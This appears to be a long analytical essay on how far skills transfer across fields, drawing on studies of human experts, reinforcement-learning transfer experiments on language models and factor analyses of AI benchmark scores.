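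Harrison and Schunn's study is good evidence that the habits of careful experimenting carry over from one science to another, but weak evidence that a biologist could do a psychologist's research. The computer listed the features worth studying, so participants didn't need to know the field to think of them. Harrison and Schunn had also altered two of the six effects in each problem to differ from what the published research would suggest, which made specialist knowledge less useful.

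Researchers keep much of their skill in a new field, whereas the runner lost all of his. Schunn and Anderson suggest that the difference depends on how familiar an expert's usual problems are. Chess players often meet similar positions, so recognising them is a large part of their skill, but recognition helps scientists less because their problems are new by definition. Schunn and Anderson inferred that fairly general computer programs could automate substantial parts of scientific reasoning. They note that their task didn't involve coming up with research questions or theories, where knowing a field well might matter most.

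### The pivot penalty

These studies lasted about an hour or less per problem. Hill and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), used millions of papers and patents to study what happens when scientists and inventors change direction in their careers. For papers, they measured the size of a change by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author's recent papers cited. A new paper scores 0 if it cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals.

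They then checked how often papers became hits, meaning among the 5% most cited in their field and year. Hits made up 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' previous work and 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. The penalty held across fields and career stages and has grown over the past five decades.

Scientists who change topic may differ from those who don't. For example, they might be struggling in their old field or treating the new topic as a side project. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that gave many researchers a reason to move at once. The COVID-19 pandemic drew scientists from many fields into studying the virus, and those who moved further from their earlier research had less impact. Retractions of important papers pushed researchers out of the areas that depended on them, and their new work also had less impact. This makes it more likely that the move itself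 causes much of the penalty.

However, citations reflect a paper's reception as well as its quality. A newcomer has fewer colleagues who will read the work, and may not know how to present it so that specialists notice it. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version, praises the data but raises other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also questions using journals rather than fields to measure how far a researcher has moved. If some of the penalty comes from reputation, the loss of skill is smaller than the drop from 7.4% to 2.2% suggests.

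The penalty is compatible with Harrison and Schunn's results, because a scientist can keep their skill at designing experiments and still choose a question that specialists settled years ago.

### Test scores and job performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so skill may be less narrow than the evidence above suggests. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who were good at Classics tended to be good at French, mathematics and telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between almost all mental tests, and they call whatever the tests have in common general mental ability. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann (2020) argue that solving problems is the essence of intelligence. If they are right, general ability should help in any job that involves solving problems.

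General mental ability helps people perform well at work, but psychologists disagree about how much. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) estimated its correlation with job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

Personnel psychologists disagree mainly about a statistical correction. Suppose a company tests 100 applicants and hires the 20 with the highest scores. These 20 have similar scores, so the test will hardly predict which of them does best, even if it would have predicted very well among all 100. Researchers who have data only on the 20 therefore adjust the correlation between scores and job performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that most of the studies tested existing employees, who had not been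 hired for their scores on that test. Their range of scores was probably not much narrower than among applicants, so a large correction makes the test look more predictive than it is. Other personnel psychologists have defended the larger correction, and the true correlation may be somewhat above 0.31.

With a correlation of 0.51, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen workers would be the better worker about 67% of the time, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.31, the figure would be about 60%. Predictions this accurate are useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but they are weak evidence about any one of them. In the revised estimates, tests of job knowledge, with a correlation of 0.40, predicted performance better than tests of general ability.

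### Why abilities correlate when training doesn't spread

A correlation between memory and reasoning doesn't imply that improving someone's memory will improve their reasoning. As with AI models, a shared cause can raise many scores at once. In people, the cause might be better health, more schooling or favourable genes, and practising one test changes none of these.

Suppose two tests, A and B, each have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between them is 0.5. People who score 115 on A without any practice will score 107.5 on B, on average. Now suppose someone who would normally score 100 on both tests practises A until they reach 115. If the practice taught them only about A, we should still expect them to score 100 on B. We should make different predictions about B for people with the same score on A if their scores have different causes.

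If everyone practised A by the same amount, everyone's score would go up by 15 points and the correlation would still be 0.5. The test would rank people as well as before, but anyone predicting B with a rule based on the old scores would now expect too much from everyone. So practice can undermine the level claim made at the start without affecting the ranking claim.

This explanation doesn't require general ability to be a single thing in the brain. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each one drew on a large sample of small, separate abilities, since any two large samples would overlap. Like Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, Thomson's implies that practising one test will hardly help with most others. We can't tell from correlations between test scores whether he was right, but the near-zero far transfer in the training studies is consistent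 with general ability whether or not he was.

Selection may also explain part of experts' performance, as with chess masters. The psychologists in Schunn and Anderson's study may have become professors partly because they already had good experimental habits.

### Are there only four skills?

A much more optimistic view comes from Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong. Lightcone's staff are mostly generalists who might work on software one month and renovate a building the next. In *There are only four skills*, Habryka proposes these categories:

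- *Design:* writing, laying out a web page or a room, preparing a legal defence, planning the structure of complicated software.
- *Technical:* programming, mathematical proofs, rough numerical estimates, reading scientific papers.
- *Management:* hiring, giving feedback, dealing with office politics.
- *Physical:* sports, dancing, building work.

Habryka claims that someone good at one task in a category can become an expert at any other task in it within six months, while moving to a new category often takes a year or more. For example, a smart web designer could learn to hold their own against the company's lawyers in three months, but an engineer promoted to manager would struggle for at least a year. Habryka formed the theory mostly by watching colleagues learn new jobs, and calls it highly speculative.

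Most of the studies above don't test this directly, because they gave experts less than an hour on an unfamiliar problem rather than six months, but some of their results fit it quite well. The chemists, whose skills are technical, did badly at a problem that was mostly about policy and management. The graduate students in biology and psychology did well at each other's experiments, which were both technical. The Latin America specialists argued less thoroughly than the Soviet specialists, though they might have done as well after six months of reading about Soviet farms.

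The evidence is weaker for Habryka's further claim that general intelligence and conscientiousness explain most of the differences in performance across a wide range of tasks. A correlation of 0.31 means that general ability accounts for about 10% of the variation in job performance, and even Schmidt and Hunter's 0.51 would mean only 26%. Both estimates already adjust for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. Intelligence may matter more while someone is learning a job than after they have done it for years, which would help Habryka's case but wouldn't show that experience matters little.

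The pivot penalty is also a problem for the theory, since scientists who change topic usually stay within the technical category and often have more than six months. The seriousness of the problem depends on what "expert" means, because being among the 5% most cited is a much higher standard than doing a job competently. When a commenter objected that a good programmer couldn't become a working mathematician in six months, Habryka agreed that research mathematics is one of the hardest cases and that the claim is partly about reaching a level at which people would pay for the work. This reading makes the theory more plausible but less informative about original research.

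Other commenters thought that Habryka underestimated what experts know. A mechanical engineer wrote that experts solve problems a newcomer wouldn't know existed. Another commenter, whose first company made sensors, said that asking one question at the start about what the market required would have saved two years, a few million dollars and the company. A team of generalists will have trouble noticing mistakes like this, because someone who doesn't know to ask a question also won't notice when a colleague fails to ask it. In Schraagen's cola study, the outsiders' experiments looked sensible, and it took specialists to see that they probably wouldn't work.

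## Training experiments on AI models

Experts who move to a new field seem to keep their general habits of work and lose whatever depended on knowing the old field. We can't assume the same is true of AI models, because they learn so differently from people.

### Do the human findings apply?

A large language model faces much less of a trade-off between fields than a person, who can't spend the same ten years on both chess and chemistry. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of its training, the model learns to predict text from almost every field that people have written about. The chemists in the Soviet farming study didn't know how collective farms worked, but a large model's training text probably includes descriptions of them.

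Developers can also train a model on almost any skill, and every copy of that model then has the skill. So even if skills hardly transferred between tasks, a company could train its model separately on each task it cared about.

The analogy may also compare the wrong stages of learning. A child who does memory exercises for six weeks already has a brain that evolution shaped for learning. Pretraining may do for a model some of what evolution did for the child. If so, the studies of short courses are more relevant to the narrower training that follows pretraining.

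The main argument for the analogy is that models may improve task by task, with each gain coming from training aimed at that task. Someone who wants to play chess well studies openings and plays many games, rather than spending years on the general skill of learning chess. "AI research" may similarly be a name for many skills that a model has to learn separately. Developers could then make a model good at any skill they chose, but not at every skill, because each one requires computing power and exercises that somebody has to prepare.

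It seems plausible that models will prepare the exercises themselves when the answers are checkable, since posing a good problem may take less expertise than solving it. Somebody still has to notice when a model has learned a trick that scores well in the exercise but fails outside it, and that may take experience in the field.

This is hard to settle by looking at the models that companies release. OpenAI's o3 model was surprisingly good at working out where a photograph was taken, but outsiders couldn't tell whether this was far transfer because they didn't know whether OpenAI had trained it on that task.

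Controlled experiments avoid this problem. They also avoid the selection effects that complicate studies of chess masters, because researchers can make identical copies of a model, train each on a different subject and compare them.

### Integrated and attached abilities

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes two extremes for how a superhuman ability might relate to a model's other abilities. His example is writing very fast programs for the chips that train AI models.

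If the ability is shallowly attached, the model has something like a narrow tool for writing these programs. It can use the tool smoothly, but the knowledge in it is of little use for other tasks. Developers could in principle separate the ability into a small, weak model, and people could use that model nearly as well.

If the ability is deeply integrated, the model writes fast programs by combining general reasoning with strategies it learned through practice, some of which also work on other problems. With a little extra training, it could apply those strategies in a very different field. Nobody could transfer the ability alone to a weak model, because a small copy would either be much worse at writing the programs or be quite capable in general.

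Greenblatt thought the leading models of 2025 were much closer to the attached extreme for most of their skills, especially the ones developers had trained most heavily. He expects models to become more integrated as they improve, and to be mostly integrated by the time they can do virtually all intellectual work. But he thinks they may still be worse than people at integrating what they learn, because they can make up for it with speed and knowledge.

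The distinction matters for forecasting because an attached programming ability is weak evidence about other abilities. Greenblatt's evidence for a shift towards integration was mostly his general impression of how models improve. He also cited a study in which models could describe habits they had acquired in training, but a model might describe a habit without being able to use it on a new problem.

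### Learning from rewards and learning by imitation

Most of the experiments below use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, describe a common version of it, which works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
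3. The program compares each answer's reward, *r*, with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the answer's "advantage" is *A* = (*r* − average) / standard deviation.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The words in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words in answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A limit discourages large changes in a single update.
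5. The model moves on to new problems, and the process repeats.

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Yang and colleagues had this problem with one small model, which never found a right answer in several subjects, so they had to start from a version that other developers had already trained to follow instructions.

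The automatic check of an answer depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared final answers in mathematics with known ones, ran programs on tests, and used a small AI model to judge whether answers to science questions had the same meaning as the reference answers. According to *Golden Goose* (2026), developers typically discard problems with long or open-ended solutions, such as medical diagnosis.

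In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model writes worked solutions, and researchers keep the ones that reach the right result and train a weaker model to reproduce them word by word. The weaker model therefore learns a style of reasoning that may be quite unlike its own. With rewards, it learns only from answers it could already produce, at least occasionally.

### Training on mathematics alone

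In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained both copies on the same mathematics problems. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on four benchmarks of each kind.

| | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
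| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (conversation, common sense, following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The two copies ended up about equally good at mathematics, but imitation more than halved the average score on tasks that need little reasoning. The imitator seems to have learned from its teacher to deliberate at length, and to have done so on every kind of task. When Huan and colleagues asked it for a resignation email, its answer was full of words like "wait" and "alternatively". Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would not have known that the two copies differed so much.

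Most of the gain of about 21 points in other reasoning comes from a single planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. This makes the gain less impressive as evidence of far transfer. Models trained by imitation improved even more on that benchmark. Qwen3-14B-Base had been pretrained but not yet trained to behave like an assistant, so almost any further training might have helped it to answer these questions properly. On the other three benchmarks, training with rewards added 15 points in science, 11 in programming and 3 in medicine.

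The advantage of rewards over imitation may also be limited to certain subjects. *LUMOS* (2026) found a large advantage on mathematics benchmarks but no consistent advantage on programming benchmarks, where imitation sometimes did better.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reward training. They compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reward training. On average, the trained models scored 2.9 percentage points higher in the subjects they had trained on and 3.2 points lower in others. The average loss means little, however, because the results varied so much. Two of the models came from the same training method and differed mainly in size, but outside their own subject the smaller one lost 23 points and the larger one gained 24.

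In a controlled experiment, researchers trained each copy of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems in either mathematics, programming or subjects that require a lot of knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but training on either made the model worse at questions about law, finance and medicine. Training on the knowledge questions helped with mathematics but, strangely, not with other knowledge questions. The gap in performance between the practised subject and the rest widened as training went on.

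Hu and colleagues also trained a different small model on mathematics. The gap was again about 5 points, but scores in other subjects rose by 1.4 points, whereas the first model's had fallen by 1.8. Both models therefore improved most in the subject they were trained on.

### Subjects that need their own data

Cheng and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time, then tested them on all six subjects in their collection. The results fell into two groups:

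- *Gained from training elsewhere:* mathematics, programming and science.
- *Needed their own data:* logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a short program will do without running it) and questions about tables.

Training on other subjects helped with easy mathematics and programming problems, but much less with competition problems. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on hard mathematics problems, instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, raised the score on one competition from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on a set of simple programming problems from 82.3% to 73.1%.

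Their most striking comparison involves zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on the mathematics competition and 0.5% on the puzzles. Cheng and colleagues' own model, trained on all six subjects, scored 34.9% on the competition and 45.2% on the puzzles. Some of the puzzle failures may come from wrongly formatted answers, but a person who was better than another at competition mathematics would hardly ever be so much worse at logic puzzles.

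Later experiments give conflicting results about which subjects help most with others. Yang and colleagues used the same six subjects with smaller models. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0, and mathematics was among the least useful subjects overall. But in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which compares four subjects, mathematics was the most useful. Training on it improved performance in all three of the others, while training on database queries slightly worsened performance in mathematics. These experiments used different models, subjects and measures, so there is probably no general answer to whether mathematics transfers well.

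Yang and colleagues also looked at why transfer varies. At each step, training calculates a direction in which to change the model's parameters. If the directions for two subjects are similar, a small step that improves one should improve the other. The direction for tables was similar to those for simulation, science and logic, but the directions for mathematics and programming had little in common with those for any other subject, or with each other. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already covered mathematics and programming so thoroughly that further training only improved specialised skills.

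This is close to a measurable version of Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements, which were hard to test because nobody could say what counted as an element. However, it predicts only the effect of small steps. Mathematics and programming scores improved when Yang and colleagues shifted practice towards other subjects, although the directions did not predict this.

Mixing subjects worked well in both sets of experiments. In Yang and colleagues' tests, practice on an even mixture beat practice in any single subject on all six subjects. One model's average score rose from 17.8% to 31.8% with the even mixture, and to 33.9% with a mixture chosen by how well each subject transferred. Most of the benefit therefore came from including every subject. This fits the suggestion that school raises intelligence scores through a lot of near transfer.

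All these models were far smaller than the leading ones and worked without tools. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) identifies the lack of tools as a limitation of the studies by Huan, Hu, Cheng and their colleagues. A model that can run code and check the result might transfer its skills more, since testing ideas this way is useful in many subjects.

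### New skills or existing ones

When training a model in one subject improves its performance in another, the model may have learned something new, or it may have become better at using what it already knew. The students in the tumour experiments often knew the general's plan and needed only a hint to use it. Reinforcement learning might sometimes help a model in the same way, by getting it to use knowledge it already has.

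Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards given at random, or even for wrong answers, improved some models' mathematics. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. The effect is strong in Alibaba's Qwen models and much weaker in others. Most of these transfer experiments used Qwen, which is a reason for caution about their results.

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by letting the model try each problem many times, before and after training. If the untrained model solves as many problems, training has probably just made it more reliable. On competition mathematics, the trained version of Cheng and colleagues' smaller model lost its advantage over the untrained version once both had 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, training let both the smaller and the larger model solve puzzles that the untrained versions didn't solve.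 So the subjects that improved after practice in other subjects were often ones the model already knew from pretraining, while unfamiliar subjects required direct practice.

This suggests that forecasts of AI research automation should consider how much of the work appears in pretraining data. Code and published papers are plentiful, but a researcher's reasons for abandoning an idea after two days are much less likely to be written down.

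### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Nearly all the tasks so far had answers that a computer could check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such tasks also improves open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, varying both the prompts and the source of the rewards. Some copies received rewards for correct final answers. Others received them from a reward model, an AI model trained on people's preferences to score any answer without a correct one to compare it with.

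The scores in the table are percentages. The conversation score is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

| Prompts and rewards | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, correct answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
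| Questions from many subjects, correct answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematics and programming improved by similar amounts whatever the model practised. Even 1,000 conversation prompts raised the programming score by 25 points, so the model probably had most of this ability already. By contrast, practising mathematics raised the conversation score a lot, but only to about half of what practising conversation achieved.

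More practice on questions with checkable answers didn't close the gap. An existing model trained on 46 times as many questions, with rewards for correct answers, scored 30.3% on conversation. Yin and colleagues found a similar gap with an 8-billion-parameter model. A second AI judge scored all the models much lower but ranked them in the same order. It gave 8.9% to the model trained on mathematics and 21.9% to the one trained on conversation.

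This is the most direct evidence that training on checkable tasks also improves performance on hard-to-check tasks, but that the hard-to-check tasks still lag. The evidence has two weaknesses. The reward model and the judges are all AI models and may share preferences that people don't have. The conversations were also single exchanges, so they tested whether a model can write an answer that someone prefers on a first reading, which is very different from choosing a research project.

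Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Right in the Right Way* that training that rewards only correct answers often neglects style and structure. A model that fixes a bug by rewriting half the program gets the same reward as one that changes a single line. When the researchers added a reward for resembling human work, their model made smaller changes and fixed bugs equally well.

Other researchers train models directly on hard-to-check tasks. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to compare pieces of creative writing, and changed the criteria during training so that the model couldn't learn to please a fixed judge. People preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns writing and summarising into a game of identifying the odd player out, which has a checkable result. It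 reports gains on both open-ended and checkable tasks. Whether a task is checkable therefore depends partly on how inventively researchers design rewards.

### One curve or two

The disagreement over how far such gains spread became prominent in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Scientific American dates to June 4, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The magazine reported mainly on Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but the essay also makes a claim about how different abilities progress.

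Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall, because every capability it can measure, including harder-to-measure ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". It accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but suggests that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which models failed at before they learned to do it.

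The philosopher Toby Ord expects hard-to-check tasks to follow a lower curve than checkable ones. This could mean that they improve at the same pace from a lower starting point, or that they improve more slowly. If checkable tasks reach some standard in four years, hard-to-check tasks would reach it in five if they are always a year behind, or in eight if they start at the same level but improve half as fast. A forecaster can easily allow for a constant delay, but a difference in pace makes a forecast more wrong the further ahead it goes.

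Anthropic's observation doesn't rule out either version. It covers the capabilities that Anthropic can measure, and those Ord is concerned about are the hardest to measure. Two abilities can also improve together because the company trains on both, in which case the shared curve partly reflects what the company chose to work on.

Yin and colleagues' models still scored low on conversation after far more practice on checkable tasks, but the small model improved rapidly once it practised conversation directly. These results support Ord's view if developers train only on checkable tasks, and Anthropic's if developers can find good rewards for everything else.

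The main question is therefore whether anyone can build a good enough judge of research. A reward model for conversation can learn from a huge number of quick comparisons, because most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Few people can compare two research directions that quickly, and usually nobody finds out how the rejected one would have turned out.

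## Correlations between test scores across AI models

Experiments show how training affects small models, but companies rarely reveal what they trained their leading models on. Outsiders can still compare those models' scores. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on most others, the ranking claim holds, whatever the cause.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers usually study such scores with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human mental tests. They start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then standardise each column so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model.

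The simplest version assumes that a single general ability affects every score:

score = loading × general ability + remainder

Each model has a level of general ability, and each benchmark has a loading, which measures how strongly that ability affects scores on the benchmark. The rest of a model's score reflects luck and any skills that only that benchmark requires. Assuming these remainders are unrelated across benchmarks, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

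Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for programming, 0.8 for mathematics and 0.6 for conversation. Programming and mathematics will then correlate at 0.72, programming and conversation at 0.54, and mathematics and conversation at 0.48. Researchers know only the correlations, so they work backwards to the loadings. The square of programming's loading is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in programming scores, compared with 36% for conversation.

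With more benchmarks, one factor may fit badly, and researchers can add more factors. Deciding how many to keep takes judgement. Under one common rule, parallel analysis, researchers keep a factor only if it accounts for more variation than expected in a table of random numbers of the same size. Results depend heavily on the rule and the data. As Zhu recounts in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one team found three factors among 29 language models and another found eight among 60.

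In 2024, Ilić and Gignac reported a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with a correlation of about 0.6. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" was a better name for the factor than "intelligence".

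### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu looked for the same pattern in much newer models, using scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis tests every model in the same way. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting for how much it reasons.

Zhu calls four of the benchmarks economic because they imitate paid work. For example, GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, and in τ³-Banking a model handles banking requests while following the bank's policies. The other eight cover areas such as graduate-level science, physics, scientific programming and reading long documents.

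Zhu's main results come from only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation.

Release date could explain these correlations, since newer models are better at nearly everything. It accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Zhu therefore used release date to predict each benchmark score, subtracted the prediction, and repeated the analysis on what was left. The largest factor's share fell to 59.6%.

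Zhu decided in advance that a drop of 15 percentage points would confirm the importance of release date. The drop was 14.9 points, so Zhu reported that the prediction had failed. The near miss doesn't matter much, because the 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date therefore seems to explain part of the general factor, but we can't tell how much.

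The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training. It is most useful for comparing models released at about the same time, because a shared trend can't distinguish them.

### Predicting a hidden benchmark

Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something that a general score misses. In the structural test, Zhu checked whether they form a separate factor after adjusting for release date. They did not, since parallel analysis retained only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but so did a test of broad knowledge and a programming test that Zhu had classed as academic.

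The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores:

1. Zhu set aside a fifth of the configurations.
2. For the rest, Zhu summarised the other eleven benchmarks, either as a single average or as three factors.
3. A statistical method learned how each summary related to the hidden benchmark.
4. Zhu used it to predict the hidden scores of the configurations set aside, then repeated the process until every configuration had been in that group.

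Release date and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores, the single average explained 77%, and the three factors explained 81%. The three factors reduced squared error by 0.037 relative to the single average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), a small but fairly consistent improvement. They also improved predictions of the eight academic benchmarks, by 0.048 on average, so their advantage over the single average is not specific to economic tasks.

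The tests disagree because they set very different standards. Twelve standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 12. Before the date adjustment, the largest component accounted for 9.53, leaving 2.47 for the rest. The second component needed 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, nearly two thirds of the remainder, but had 0.91. The predictive test required only a small, consistent improvement, which a dimension too weak to count as a factor can provide.

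However, the improvement appeared with linear methods, which predict a hidden score from a weighted sum. With tree-based methods, the three factors did worse than the single average, by 0.23 in one case and 0.18 in the other. These methods sort models into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a factor score is above 0.5, and predict from the results of similar models.

Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted better even from the single average. Tree-based methods also tend to need more data, and 96 configurations is not many. Favoring the linear methods seems reasonable, but Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method. A gain of four percentage points that reverses with another method is also weak evidence for extra dimensions.

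The 77% is more important for forecasting, since it suggests that we can often predict a model's standing on a new benchmark from its average on others. Some predictions were still far off, such as those for GDPval, which underrated one version of Grok 4.3 by 1.14 standard deviations. The test was also fairly easy, because Zhu could use three economic benchmarks to predict the fourth. Zhu didn't try hiding all four, which would be more like predicting performance at a kind of work that nobody has measured.

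### Is general ability just size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. The paper uses the scores of 4,395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard across 19 question types, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between question types was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and larger models scored higher on it.

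Kearns then built an alternative in which size affects several abilities, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. This produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. It predicted hidden question types better than an earlier method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

The case against a general ability is weaker than it looks. Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without using model size and got almost the same factors, with 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split because the scores were rescaled, rather than because size was accounted for. Even if a factor closely follows size, it may still reflect a real ability, because developers make models better at many things partly by making them larger.

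*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures on the same leaderboard. One with a general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark fitted well and predicted held-out answers at least as accurately as any of the others. Hardy and colleagues also warn that many entries are slightly modified copies of a few base models. Four thousand such entries contain much less information than the same number of independently developed models.

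Krakauer asks whether the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. The share fell to 80% for models from the next six months, and to 64% for later models, many of them trained to reason at length. In people, the comparable figure is typically 40–60%.

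Krakauer takes the decline as a sign of growing specialisation, but the three groups contained only eight, seven and four models. The later models also scored close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation except noise.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that removing the largest component from five benchmarks left mostly negative correlations among what remained of the scores, averaging −0.24. But that component was close to a simple average of the five, and subtracting an average from five numbers leaves remainders that add up to zero, so some must be high when others are low. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25, even if no developer has specialised in anything.

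Krakauer got a more robust result by removing the trend over time. The largest component still accounted for 77% of the variation in those five benchmarks, down from 90%. This analysis covered 19 models. Like Zhu's adjustment, it suggests that models that are better than others of their time tend to be better at many things.

### Why correlations shrink among the best models

The scores of Krakauer's later models may also have correlated less because the models were more alike, just as test scores correlate less among employees who were all hired for their high scores. This matters for forecasting AI research automation because forecasters are mostly interested in the few best models.

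Let *r* be the correlation between benchmarks A and B across all models. Suppose we pick a group by its scores on A, and let *u* be the group's standard deviation on A divided by that of all models. The correlation within the group is then

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

This example uses Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 and assumes that the best models' scores on test A are 0.3 times as spread out as all models' scores. With standardised scores, a model's expected score on test B is 0.79 times its score on A, and actual scores scatter around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.79²), or about 0.61. Among the best models, differences on A produce a spread of only 0.79 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24 on B, while the scatter is still 0.61. The correlation among the best models is therefore 0.24 / √(0.24² + 0.61²), or about 0.36.

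The table gives results for other groups. The last column is the chance that whichever of two models scores higher on A also scores higher on B, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Spread on A, relative to all models | Correlation between A and B | Better model on A is also better on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 58% |

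These figures are rough. Zhu's 0.79 is a rank correlation, whereas the formula is for ordinary correlations. The formula also assumes the scatter is the same for strong and weak models. If leading companies specialise in different things, the scatter among their models could be larger and the correlation lower still.

Scores on A are as useful as before for roughly predicting a model's score on B, because the typical error is still 0.61. But the best models differ by less than this error, so their scores on A are of little help in ranking them on B. A correlation of 0.79 can therefore be good evidence that next year's models will beat this year's on both benchmarks, even if it helps little in identifying which of this year's top five would make the best researcher.

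Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own data, in which the median correlation between benchmarks is 0.73. METR's time horizon results cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only recent models can more easily produce a different ranking from other benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because their scores are strongly correlated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. It is designed for data in which many scores are missing, since evaluators rarely run old models on new benchmarks. The paper had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

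The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. It predicts a model's score as

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

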